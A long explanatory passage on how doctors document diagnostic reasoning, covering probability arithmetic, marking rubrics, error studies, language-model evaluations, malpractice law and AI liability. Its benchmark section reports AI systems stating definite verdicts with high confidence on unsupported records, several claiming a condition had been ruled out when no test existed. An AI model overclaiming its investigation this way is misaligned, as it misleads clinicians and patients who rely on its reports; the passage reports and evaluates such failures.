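A positive result would have been much less informative. Its likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.60, about 1.6, which would have raised the chance of an embolism from 15% to only 22%. With these figures, the test helps rule out an embolism but is poor for diagnosing one, so a doctor would still need a scan after a positive result.

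Many doctors would shorten line 4 to "D-dimer negative, embolism excluded". That leaves out the probability estimated before the test, which is the number the conclusion depends on most. If the woman had been coughing blood and had a swollen leg, the doctor might have started at 50%, and the same negative test would have left an 11% chance of a clot, but the short version would be identical. For someone else to check the step, the note has to include the estimate before the test and the findings behind it, the test and its result, and the probability that remains. It should also include the probability at which the doctor is willing to stop looking. Arithmetic can't set that level, because the doctor has to weigh a missed clot against the radiation and other harms of scanning many healthy people.

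Few doctors write out likelihood ratios, and they don't need to. "Low risk on the hospital's clot score, D-dimer negative, no scan under the protocol" gives the same information if the reader can look up the score and the protocol. Two assumptions are still worth checking. The first is that the 95% applies to this patient, which it may not if she already takes a blood thinner. The second is that the doctor estimated the 15% without knowing the test result, since otherwise the result counts twice. The times in the audit log can help check the second assumption.

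### How teachers mark it

Medical educators have turned part of this into a marking scheme. Baker and colleagues published the IDEA tool in 2015 for medical students' admission notes. It is named for its four parts: interpretive summary, differential diagnosis, explanation of reasoning, and alternatives. In 2022, Schaye and colleagues published Revised-IDEA for doctors in training. It keeps the four parts but makes the last two more specific, requiring the writer to explain the leading diagnosis and then the alternatives.

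The woman's note would score well under all four headings. But none of them specifically requires dangerous conditions, the remaining doubt or what would change the plan, so a note without lines 5 to 7 could also score well. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) describe Revised-IDEA as a measure of how well a doctor writes down reasoning in a note. They add that it doesn't assess whether the stated uncertainty is well judged or whether the written explanation actually led to the answer.

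Senior doctors rarely have time to mark trainees' notes, so Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, tried to automate the marking. They used admission notes by internal medicine trainees at New York University and the University of Cincinnati. Clinicians gave 1,150 older notes one score from 0 to 2 for the differential and another from 0 to 2 for the explanation of the leading and alternative diagnoses together. A differential earned full marks if it named specific diagnoses, rather than categories such as "cardiac", and put them in an explicit order. The team trained language models on these scores and tested the best ones on 247 newer notes.

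At NYU the best model was a small one that the university had built from its own clinical notes. It reached 0.87 at picking out notes with a 0 for the differential, 0.89 for those with a 2, and 0.85 for notes with a well-explained diagnosis. Each figure is the chance that the model ranks a note that deserves the score above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model reached only 0.57 on the older notes for a differential score of 1, and the team eventually gave a 1 to any note that the model had classed as neither a 0 nor a 2. At Cincinnati, a different language model reached 0.75 on the explanation.

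For the differential, the Cincinnati team did better with a simpler program. It finds the names of diagnoses in the text and gives 0 for fewer than two different diagnoses, 2 for two with wording that ranks them, and 1 for anything else. This rule agrees well with expert markers because the mark rewards the form of a differential, so a trainee who ranks two wrong diagnoses can get a 2. That is good enough for feedback to trainees, which is what the team intends the scores for. The team did not use the models to mark the summary, which it considered too complex for them, and the models gave no reasons for their scores.

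### Does a missing differential cause errors?

*Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013) reports 190 confirmed diagnostic errors at a Veterans Affairs facility and a private health system in the United States. In 81.1% of these cases, the note of the first visit contained no differential diagnosis, according to I.M. Matters' *Study analyzes diagnostic errors in primary care* (2013), a report from the American College of Physicians. The researchers used software to find patients who returned unexpectedly after a primary care visit, and reviewers then read the records to confirm the errors. Doctors had missed 68 conditions, most often common ones such as pneumonia and heart failure.

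The figure doesn't show that writing a differential prevents errors, because every case in the sample was an error. To learn whether errors are more common when the differential is missing, we would also need to know how often it is missing when the diagnosis is right.

A made-up calculation shows how much depends on this. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* reviewed 2,057 randomly chosen consultations in English general practice and found a possible, likely or certain missed opportunity in 4.3% of them. Take 1,000 consultations with 43 errors, and suppose that 35 of the 43 notes have no differential, which is Singh's 81%. Everything now turns on the other 957 notes:

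| Share of error-free notes with no differential (assumed) | Error rate without a differential | Error rate with one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| 40% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

Singh's figure is consistent with both rows, even though the differential makes almost no difference to the error rate in the first and errors are six times as common without one in the second.

Nobody seems to have measured how often ordinary notes lack a differential in the clinics that Singh and colleagues studied, and hospital figures are only a rough guide. About half the admission forms at the Royal London gave a single diagnosis. In the notes that Schaye and colleagues collected, between 16% and 36% scored 0 for the differential, depending on the hospital and the year. Both sets of notes come mainly from trainees admitting patients to hospital, who have more time and sicker patients than a family doctor does.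 A family doctor may well write a single diagnosis at most visits, including the ones that go well. Candello's *CBS Assessment*, which draws on a 2014 report on malpractice cases, lists "narrow diagnostic focus" among the common failures but acknowledges that a narrow focus works for the vast majority of patients.

One later study, *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* (Al-Mutairi, Meyer and colleagues, 2016), did include records without errors. A physician who did not know which records contained errors reviewed 389 primary care records, 129 with known errors and 260 without. The physician rated each record on a set of statements, including one that the documented differential included the eventual diagnosis. Agreement with that statement correlated at 0.80 with the physician's judgement that no error had occurred, one of the strongest correlations in the study.

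This is better evidence than Singh's, but it has two weaknesses. First, the same physician made both ratings, with access to up to a year of later records, and a reviewer who has just noted that the list lacked the right diagnosis is likely to call the case an error. Second, the statement concerns whether the list contained the right diagnosis, so a doctor who wrote only "pneumonia" for a patient with pneumonia would pass. The correlation is therefore weak evidence for the value of writing down alternatives.

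*Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* covers patients who had used a program that takes a medical history and generates a list of possible diagnoses independently of the doctor. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 11 of the 69 cases (16%) where the program's list omitted the final diagnosis, and in 5 of the 69 (7%) where the list included it. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few errors it could easily be due to chance. It could also arise because unusual illnesses are hard for both the program and the doctor to diagnose.

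Larger comparisons exist for other parts of the diagnostic process. Healio's *Diagnostic errors occur in over 7% of hospitalized patients receiving general care* (2024) describes a study by Dalal and colleagues in which failures in diagnostic testing were associated with about four times the odds of an error, and failures in consulting specialists with about three times. These findings concern what doctors did and are only indirect evidence about what they wrote.

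Even a strong link between missing differentials and diagnostic errors would not show that one causes the other. A doctor who never thinks of pneumonia will neither write it down nor order the x-ray, so the same lapse would cause both the gap in the note and the missed diagnosis. In the errors that Singh and colleagues studied, reviewers found problems with the history in 56% of cases, with the examination in 47% and with ordering further tests in 57%. *Prevalence and Causes of Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients*, a chart review of people under investigation for COVID-19, acknowledges that such reviews can't establish which lapse came first. Failing to consider a disease can lead a doctor to skip a question, but skipping the question can also keep the disease from coming to mind. These studies do not establish that requiring a differential makes doctors more accurate. The defensible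 reason to require one is that without it a reviewer can't see what the doctor ruled out.

### Language models by the same standard

A language model can produce a list like the woman's in seconds, but keeping each alternative open until the evidence rules it out is harder. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 29 published teaching cases in stages, starting with the differential and moving on to tests, final diagnosis and treatment. The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential, where they often fell short of a fully correct answer on more than 80% of questions. Rao and colleagues conclude that clinicians preserve uncertainty while models "collapse prematurely" onto one answer, a fault that doctors call premature closure.

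The scores are weaker evidence of premature closure than they look. The models had to select every condition that applied, and an answer counted as fully correct only if it included all the right options and no wrong ones. A model that judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time will get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85^10), even if it never settles on a diagnosis too early. A model that lists one condition too many fails just as one that stops at the first does. In the paper's regression, accuracy on differential questions was only 8 percentage points below accuracy on the reference type of question. The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning settings off and tested no doctors, so the study can't show that clinicians would have done better. It does show that a correct final diagnosis is poor evidence of a complete differential.

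Script concordance tests measure something closer to the step from 15% to 2%. Each item describes a patient and adds a new fact, and the test-taker rates how far that fact changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment, from −2 to +2, with 0 for no change (PCMED Project, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*). The score depends on agreement with a panel of experts. McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave 750 such items to ten models. According to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, the best model scored 67.8%, and the models as a group performed like first- or second-year medical students and below senior trainees. The models chose +2 and −2 too often and 0 too rarely, and they treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time.

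In the woman's case, such a model would use likelihood ratios that are too far from 1. If it treated her negative test as a hundred times less common in people with a clot, instead of eight times, it would put the remaining chance at 0.2% and might omit the warnings in line 7 as unnecessary. Part of the models' deficit may come from how they use the scale, since panels of doctors may avoid its ends out of habit. That doesn't explain the deficit on irrelevant details, where the right answer is 0 regardless of habit.

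Jiang and colleagues describe a more favourable result from a 2026 study, in which Brodeur and colleagues compared an advanced model with several hundred physicians on tasks that included generating a differential and explaining the reasoning. The model matched or beat the physicians on text-based triage and on reasoning under uncertainty. But the same review reports that Ismail and colleagues tested models on five deliberately difficult cases and found that they met 80% to 90% of the low-stakes criteria and only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones. Five cases are very few, but a "must not miss" line is meant to prevent omissions of this kind.

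These tests all supply the facts, but in a real chart the model also has to find them and notice when one is missing. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 750 cases built from the anonymized records of hospital patients. Sixteen AI systems had to search each record and answer an audit question with "yes", "no", "indeterminate" because data were missing, or "indeterminate" because the evidence was medically ambiguous. One of the ten skills tested is showing that doctors considered a condition and ruled it out.

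In one such case from the paper, a patient with a scarred liver came into hospital confused and with fluid in the abdomen. An infection of that fluid (spontaneous bacterial peritonitis) can cause the confusion, and doctors check for it by drawing off a sample. The record contained no sample, so nobody could say whether the patient had the infection. Thirteen of the 16 systems still gave a definite answer, with a stated confidence of between 78% and 100%, and seven of them asserted that peritonitis had been excluded. Only GPT-5.6 Sol pointed out that a key possibility had not been investigated, but it still answered "no". A grader who looked only at answers would have ranked the three systems that chose the correct verdict first, even though they met none of the criteria for a sound investigation.

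The pattern holds across the benchmark. The systems gave a definite answer in 21% to 55% of cases where the record could not settle the question, but declined to answer in only 7% to 17% of cases where it could. Overall accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%, and fell by 5 to 15 points when Chatrath and colleagues stopped crediting correct verdicts that involved a forbidden shortcut, such as inferring an illness from a billing code alone.

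The exact scores need some caution. A majority vote of three AI systems set nearly all the reference answers, and one of the three, GPT-5.5, also graded the reports and came first in overall accuracy. Clinicians who checked a sample agreed with the reference in 64 of 70 cases. But two clinicians reviewing the same cases agreed with each other only 80% of the time, so a score of 76% may be closer to the highest achievable in practice than it appears.

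The finding about peritonitis depends much less on such judgements, because anyone can search the record for a fluid result and see that there is none. Similarly, the benchmark's graders credit a system's claim about its own investigation only if the log of its searches supports the claim. A reviewer can check line 5 of the woman's note in the same way, by opening the x-ray report and confirming that it describes two fully expanded lungs.

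## How does malpractice law use recorded reasons?

Suppose the man with chest pain has a fatal heart attack two days after the doctor sent him home, and his widow sues for negligence. In England, and broadly in the United States too, she has to show that four things are more likely than not:

1. Duty: the doctor owed her husband care. Taking him on as a patient settles this.
2. Breach: the doctor fell below the standard of care, the level against which a court judges a clinician accused of negligence.
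3. Causation: proper care would have prevented the death.
4. Damage: she and her husband suffered a loss for which the law gives compensation.

Malpractice law uses recorded reasons as evidence, mostly about whether the doctor breached the standard of care. Sound reasoning is not itself an element of the claim. A doctor who guesses the right treatment has not breached the standard, and a well-argued note doesn't excuse care that falls below it.

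Some claims fail on causation even though the doctor gave the patient no thought. In the English case of Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital (1969), three night watchmen came to a casualty department vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty did not examine them and sent word that they should go home and see their own doctors. One died of arsenic poisoning within hours. The judge found a clear breach of duty, but his widow lost because the antidote could not have reached him in time.

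### Three tests of the standard of care

English courts take their main test of breach from Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957). John Bolam fractured his hip sockets during electroconvulsive therapy, which the hospital gave him without a muscle relaxant and with little physical restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that "a responsible body of medical men" accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do something else. The jury found for the hospital.

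The Bolam test is about what the doctor did. To meet it, the defence calls respected colleagues who say they might have done the same. These experts can supply an argument that the doctor never wrote down. Even with the shortened note, which read only "reflux", an expert could testify that two normal troponins three hours apart justified sending the man home. But the expert can't supply the facts, so the test results and their times matter more to a Bolam defence than the doctor's explanation of them.

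American courts traditionally relied on custom in much the same way. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A new standard of care for medical liability* (2025) quotes a typical formula, which measures a physician against the profession's "customary and proper methods" of diagnosis and treatment. One objection is that a whole profession can have a bad habit, which its own experts will defend.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dealt with part of this objection in Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing trouble. A nurse twice called the senior paediatric doctor, who did not come, and the boy's breathing then failed, causing a cardiac arrest and brain damage. The doctor's failure to attend was a breach of duty. But she said that even if she had come, she would not have intubated him (put a breathing tube into his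 windpipe), which was the only thing that would have saved him. The case depended on whether not intubating him would have been negligent. Five experts said a competent doctor would have intubated him, while three said the procedure was too risky for a child who seemed well between attacks.

The court held that a judge need not accept an expert opinion just because the expert is eminent and sincere. The opinion must have a logical basis, which means that the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a conclusion they can defend. The court added that a judge would rarely be right to reject the views of competent experts, and it found that the three defence experts met this standard. The doctor had made no decision about the tube to record, so the reasoning the court examined came from the experts, years later.

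The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, has moved further from custom. It publishes "restatements", which summarize the law and recommend improvements, and in May 2024 it approved its first one devoted to medical malpractice. The restatement requires the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances (quoted in epocrates' *Malpractice*, 2025). UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a chapter of a law school casebook, explains that custom informs this standard without determining it. A jury can therefore find that a common practice is not good enough. According to *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), the restatement also embraces evidence-based guidelines but leaves open how courts should treat guidelines of uneven quality.

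A restatement binds nobody until a state's courts adopt it, in whole or in part. Where they do, a doctor's own reasons should become more useful. Under a custom test, a doctor who followed custom hardly needs an explanation. If a jury may set custom aside, or count a published guideline as evidence against the doctor, a note written that day explaining why this patient was different helps.

### When a wrong decision is defensible

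Courts judge a doctor's decision by what a competent doctor could have known at the time, so a patient's widow can't win a malpractice suit just by showing that the diagnosis was wrong. A competent doctor who sends home patients with a 1% risk of a heart attack will be wrong in one case out of a hundred.

Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority (1984) is close to a legal test of a differential diagnosis. Two consultants thought their patient probably had tuberculosis, but they also considered Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was often fatal without early treatment. They operated to take a sample from the patient's chest instead of waiting several weeks for the tuberculosis test. The operation damaged a nerve to the vocal cords, and the disease turned out to be tuberculosis. An expert for the patient said the operation should never have happened. The House of Lords found for the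 doctors because other responsible experts supported the decision, and a judge may not find negligence merely by preferring one respectable school of thought to another.

The consultants' defence depended on their having taken Hodgkin's disease seriously before the operation. If they had operated with only tuberculosis in mind, citing the danger of missing a cancer would have looked like a later excuse.

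New York's highest court made a similar condition explicit in Nestorowich v Ricotta (2002). Judges there may tell a jury that a doctor is not liable for an error of judgement only if there is evidence that the doctor considered and chose among several medically acceptable alternatives. The surgeon in that case had mistakenly cut off the blood supply to a healthy kidney while removing a tumour. Since this did not involve a choice between alternatives, the trial judge should not have given the jury that instruction. A doctor can testify to having made a choice, but a differential recorded in the chart is the only account of it from before the outcome.

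### Which alternatives the patient must hear about

Patients can also sue if nobody told them about a risk or another option. In Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), a small pregnant woman with diabetes faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, partly because she believed that most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

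The UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risk in a recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternative. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The Bolam test, which judges doctors by their colleagues' practice, therefore no longer governs the disclosure of risks.

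Montgomery did not make clear who decides which alternatives are reasonable. In McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board (2023), a man of 39 died after fluid built up around his heart. His widow argued that the cardiologist should have offered him an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. The cardiologist had not considered such a drug appropriate because the patient wasn't in pain when she saw him and the diagnosis of an inflamed heart lining was uncertain. The Supreme Court held that doctors decide which treatments are reasonable, subject to the Bolam test. It gave the example of a doctor who identifies ten possible treatments and judges, with the support of responsible professional opinion, that only four are reasonable. That doctor must discuss those four with the patient but needn't mention the other six.

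Together, the two rulings suggest that a useful record of consent should list the reasonable options and material risks the doctor discussed, and anything the patient said that made a risk more important to them. The law does not require a sentence on the six rejected treatments, but without one the doctor may struggle to show that she used her judgement to reject them, which McCulloch protects, and didn't just forget them. For the man with chest pain, staying in hospital for more heart tests was arguably a reasonable alternative to going home. Line 11 of his note records that he understood and agreed to the advice about returning, but nothing in it shows that the doctor offered him the choice of staying.

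### The chart as evidence

A clinical note is hearsay, which means a statement from outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof of what it describes. American courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine a piece of paper. Charts usually get in under the exception for business records, which in the federal courts is Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It has three main conditions:

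1. someone with knowledge of the event made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time;
2. the organization kept the record in the course of its regular activity;
3. making such records was its regular practice.

The hospital's records manager can certify all this without the doctor's help. The other side can still keep the note out of evidence by showing that its source or the circumstances in which it was made are untrustworthy.

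A widow suing her husband's doctor can use the doctor's note as evidence without the business-records exception to the hearsay rule, because the rules do not treat an opponent's own statement as hearsay. The doctor needs that exception to use the same note as a defence, so a late or irregular entry is easier to use against its author than in the author's favour.

Courts sometimes reject a record as evidence because it was made for use in litigation. In Palmer v Hoffman (1943), a railway wanted to use a statement that its driver, who had since died, had given two days after a collision at a crossing. The US Supreme Court refused to treat the statement as a business record, although the railway took such statements routinely, because its main use was "in litigating, not in railroading". A long justification that a doctor writes after receiving a lawyer's letter has the same problem.

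England abolished the exclusion of hearsay in civil cases, and the Civil Evidence Act 1995 leaves judges to decide how much weight a hearsay statement deserves. It lists factors such as whether the person made the statement at the time of the events and whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent. Judges tend to trust documents more than memories. In a commercial case, Gestmin v Credit Suisse (2013), the judge explained that people rewrite their memories each time they recall an event and that preparing for a trial makes this worse. Later courts have warned against treating this as a rule. But a doctor who has since seen several thousand other patients will often have no real memory of the case to compare with the note.

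Missing and altered records can hurt a defendant more than bad ones. In Public Health Trust of Dade County v Valcin (1987), a Florida hospital could not produce the surgeon's report of an operation. The state's supreme court ruled that if a hospital's failure to keep a required record prevents a patient from proving a case, the jury should presume negligence unless the hospital proves otherwise. Federal courts are more lenient about lost electronic data. A judge may tell the jury to assume the data was unfavorable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. *Tipping the Scales*, advice from the malpractice insurer Copic, warns that even a late entry after a bad outcome invites speculation.

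In American lawsuits, each side obtains documents from the other before trial in a process called discovery. Patients' lawyers now ask for the audit log as well as the chart. In Vargas v Lee (2019), a New York appeals court ordered a hospital to hand over its audit log for the period after a patient's surgery, because the log could show who had looked at the record and when. An audit log can also support the doctor's account.

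### "If it was not documented, it was not done"

Doctors learn this maxim in training, as David Feldman, a surgeon and consultant to the malpractice database Candello, recalls. It misstates the law in both England and the United States. A doctor may testify that they asked a question that isn't in the note, or that they always ask it, and a court may believe them.

American evidence law does contain a weaker version. Rule 803(7) lets a party use the absence of an entry to show that something did not happen, provided that the organization regularly recorded things of that kind. The proviso matters a great deal, and the arithmetic used for the blood test in the previous section shows why. Assume that an act was as likely as not to have taken place, and that nobody records acts that did not. If nurses on a ward chart 98% of the doses they give, the chance that a dose with no entry was given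 is

0.02 / (0.02 + 1) ≈ 2%.

If a doctor writes down only 40% of the questions to which the patient answers no, the chance that an unrecorded question was asked is

0.60 / (0.60 + 1) ≈ 38%.

The maxim is therefore reliable for drug doses but unreliable for questions, and it is probably even less reliable for reasons, because most charting rules don't require doctors to record them.

German law comes closest to making the maxim "not documented, not done" binding. Under section 630h of the Civil Code, if a medically necessary and significant measure is missing from the record, the court presumes that the doctor did not take it, and the doctor has to prove otherwise. The presumption covers measures and their results but not thoughts, so a court can't presume from a missing differential diagnosis that the doctor never made one.

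Jurors do not have to follow this arithmetic. If a doctor testifies three years later, "I did consider a heart attack," they may discount the testimony because any defendant would say the same, even if the lack of a note in the chart proves little.

### What insurers' data show

Candello is the data division of CRICO, which insures Harvard's doctors and hospitals against malpractice claims. Its database holds almost half a million coded cases, nearly a third of US malpractice claims and lawsuits, according to MPL Association's *The Critical Role of Clinical Documentation*. For a 2024 report, Candello analysed more than 65,000 cases that closed between 2014 and 2023. CRICO reports that 20% of the cases involved at least one documentation failure, and that such failures more than doubled the odds that a case would end with a payment to the patient. Feldman adds that illegible notes had the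 highest odds ratio.

CRICO's *For the Record* reports that the odds of payment are 140% higher in cases with a documentation failure, which is easy to misread as a 140% increase in probability. If 30% of cases without a documentation failure end in payment (an assumed figure), the odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 2.4 gives odds of 1.03, or a probability of about 51%. In this example, the chance of payment rises by about two-thirds.

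Severe harm or death occurred in 50% of the cases with documentation failures, against 41% of the others, and insurers may be more willing to pay for severe harm. This gap in severity cannot explain the whole difference in payment. Even if every severe case ended in payment and no other case did, the payment rates would be 50% and 41%, and the odds of payment would be only 44% higher for cases with documentation failures. Finer differences in severity could explain somewhat more.

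Carelessness is a more serious rival explanation because, as with missing differentials, a single lapse can cause both the harm and the gap in the record. An earlier CRICO analysis is consistent with this explanation. The odds of payment were 76% higher in cases with insufficient documentation, but 85% higher in cases with inadequate patient assessment and 145% higher in cases where a policy or protocol was broken (CRICO's *P2P Press Release*). These failures presumably often occur together, and the figures do not separate the effect of a bad note from the effect of bad care.

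Closed claims are also a selected sample. Most patients harmed by negligent care never sue, and a lawyer who finds a convincing chart may turn the case down. If good notes prevent claims, that benefit doesn't appear in the data, and notes may be worth more as a defence than the figure suggests. Candello's numbers are good evidence that claims with poor records cost insurers more, but they don't show how much a doctor would gain by documenting the same care better. They also count documentation failures of every kind, from illegible notes to missing consent forms, so they are of little use for judging the value of recorded reasons in particular.

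### Whom can a patient sue over an AI system's advice?

If the hospital's software had read the man's results and recommended sending him home, his widow could sue the doctor, the hospital or the developer, but not the software itself. Each claim would need different evidence.

A doctor who uses AI software is subject to ordinary malpractice claims, and following the software's advice is not in itself a defence. Medical Economics (2025) quotes the view that physicians still "bear the biggest risk". Hospitals risk liability if they fail to validate a tool, train staff to use it or audit its results. Before any court is involved, a contract can shift the loss through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a slide deck from a malpractice insurance provider, advises hospitals to negotiate an indemnity from the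 developer and release from the disclaimers in the developer's terms of service.

Licence terms can decide whether an AI developer is liable. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful death suit in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That ruling concerned one contract in one state. Bettelheim also quotes Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms at the University of California, Davis, as saying that courts increasingly hold the companies that design and deploy AI responsible for what it does.

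A 2024 EU directive on product liability will make claims against AI developers easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant has a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A developer that hides its model's reasoning from customers may therefore have to disclose that reasoning in court or have its product presumed defective.

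Two experiments suggest that jurors would not necessarily penalise physicians for relying on AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story in which an AI system advises a physician on treatment and the patient is harmed. The system recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged a physician who accepted advice to give standard care more favourably than one who rejected it. When the system recommended unusual care, they did not similarly favour a physician who rejected the advice.

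In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed version, about 56% sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, compared with about 73% when an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. Telling participants how often the system raised false alarms lowered that share.

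Participants in both experiments read short vignettes alone, without lawyers, experts or other jurors, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. The radiology result still points to a risk in keeping records. Software that saves its alerts creates evidence against every doctor who overrides one, including those whose decision was right given the information they had. Neither experiment tested whether a written explanation of the override would protect the doctor, though it seems the obvious safeguard.

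### The AI-drafted note and the model's own reasoning

*Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports the experts' view that clinicians who sign AI-drafted notes are responsible for mistakes in them, including in malpractice claims. As of September 2026, there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, but Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer who was one of Brady's sources, points out that this doesn't mean there are none. Many claims settle privately, and they take years.

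KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece by a former independent medical examiner in Texas, objects that this arrangement makes clinicians liable as reviewers without giving them what a real review requires: a framework, the patient's records, time to compare them and the authority to decide differently. The audit log could show whether those conditions existed. If it records that a doctor opened a two-page draft and signed it six seconds later, a lawyer will ask the jury whether anyone could have read it. The signature would still identify the responsible person, but the note would be much weaker evidence of what that person had thought.

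A reasoning trace raises harder questions, starting with who has it. If the AI provider returns only encrypted reasoning, the hospital has nothing readable to hand over in discovery, and the widow would have to seek the original from the provider, which may not have kept it. If she obtained it and it mentioned a possible tear in the aorta, but the summary on the doctor's screen did not, that would help the doctor, who never saw the warning. It would hurt the developer, whose product generated the warning but left it out of the summary.

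The rule against hearsay probably wouldn't keep the trace out of evidence, because the rule covers statements by people, and American courts have generally not treated what a machine generates by itself as hearsay. The dispute would then be about reliability. A party offering the log of a database query needs to prove only that the logging software works, while a party offering a chain of thought as the reason for a recommendation needs evidence that it is faithful. A cross-examiner can test a doctor's stated reasons by asking what the doctor would have done if a fact had been different. One could test a model the same way by rerunning it with that fact changed, provided that the developer has kept the exact version.

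### What American doctors are asking for

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, wants to move some of this liability away from its members. Its 2023 principles committed it to advocating limits on physicians' liability for using AI. Around then it also disagreed with the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose principles it read as making physicians solely liable for harm from these tools. Jesse Ehrenfeld, speaking for the AMA, called instead for "shared liability", Law360 reports. Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen told Law360 that the boards' emphasis on physicians surprised him, and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly.

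In June 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, and physicians should oversee it whenever it is used in patient care (AMA). One resolution, quoted in Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), calls for tools to have "transparent, auditable data demonstrating safety and efficacy". This requirement concerns the product as a whole, so a tool could meet it without recording why it advised sending a particular patient home.

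The AMA followed in October with a framework on liability, which it presented as a call for "clear accountability". *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarizes the argument that physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy the tools each have distinct responsibilities, and that physicians can't be the last barrier against harm from things outside their control. The framework also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

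The AMA's November 2026 policy is the most specific. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Developers would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require physicians to use a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors.

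The AMA represents the physicians whom the shield would protect, and its two positions are in tension. In June it asked that physicians oversee every use of AI in patient care, and in November it asked that they not be held liable when the AI is wrong. These positions are compatible only if oversight has limits, and the AMA gives a reasonable example of one. A system may make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to check what information it used.

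To apply such a law, a court would have to establish what data the system had received, what it showed the physician, and whether the physician used it as intended. If the software had not received the man's second troponin result when it recommended sending him home, the doctor's defence would depend on a record of the software's inputs, and at present the developer may be the only one who has that record.

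## Do clinical notes match what happened and what the doctor thought?

Courts, insurers and researchers mostly trust the chart to be accurate in two ways. They assume that the doctor really asked the questions and did the examinations it lists, and that the reasons it gives are the doctor's actual reasons. The first assumption can be true when the second is false. For example, the doctor who saw the man with chest pain might have asked every question in line 2 and still have sent him home mainly because the department was full.

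Researchers can test whether a note matches what happened by watching or recording the encounter and comparing it with the note. Few have tried, because this is expensive and doctors tend to resist audits of their work.

### Watching the doctor, then reading the note

In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) followed nine emergency doctors through 180 encounters at two American teaching hospitals. The doctors were fully licensed but still training in their specialty, and they believed they were in a time-and-motion study. An observer in the room ticked off each examination manoeuvre on a checklist, while two audio recorders captured the conversation. Researchers who had not seen the observations then read the charts.

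The researchers looked at two parts of the note that doctors often fill with ready-made text. The review of systems covers symptoms in 14 body systems, such as the heart, lungs and digestion. The physical examination records what the doctor found by looking, listening and touching. For the examination, the researchers counted only entries that implied a visible act. They counted "lungs clear to auscultation", which means the doctor used a stethoscope, but not "respirations unlabored".

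Doctors typically claimed in their notes to have covered all 14 systems of symptoms, but the recordings typically supported only five. Observation confirmed 755 of 1,961 documented symptom systems (38.5%) and 760 of 1,429 verifiable examination systems (53.2%). The first figure is low partly because in 97 of 177 notes the doctor had written that all other systems were negative, which the researchers took as a claim to have asked about all of them. When they counted only the systems that doctors named, the confirmed share rose to 54.2%, which is still poor. The scoring also favoured the doctors, because when a symptom could belong to more than one system, the researchers chose whichever reading made the doctor seem to have asked more and claimed less.

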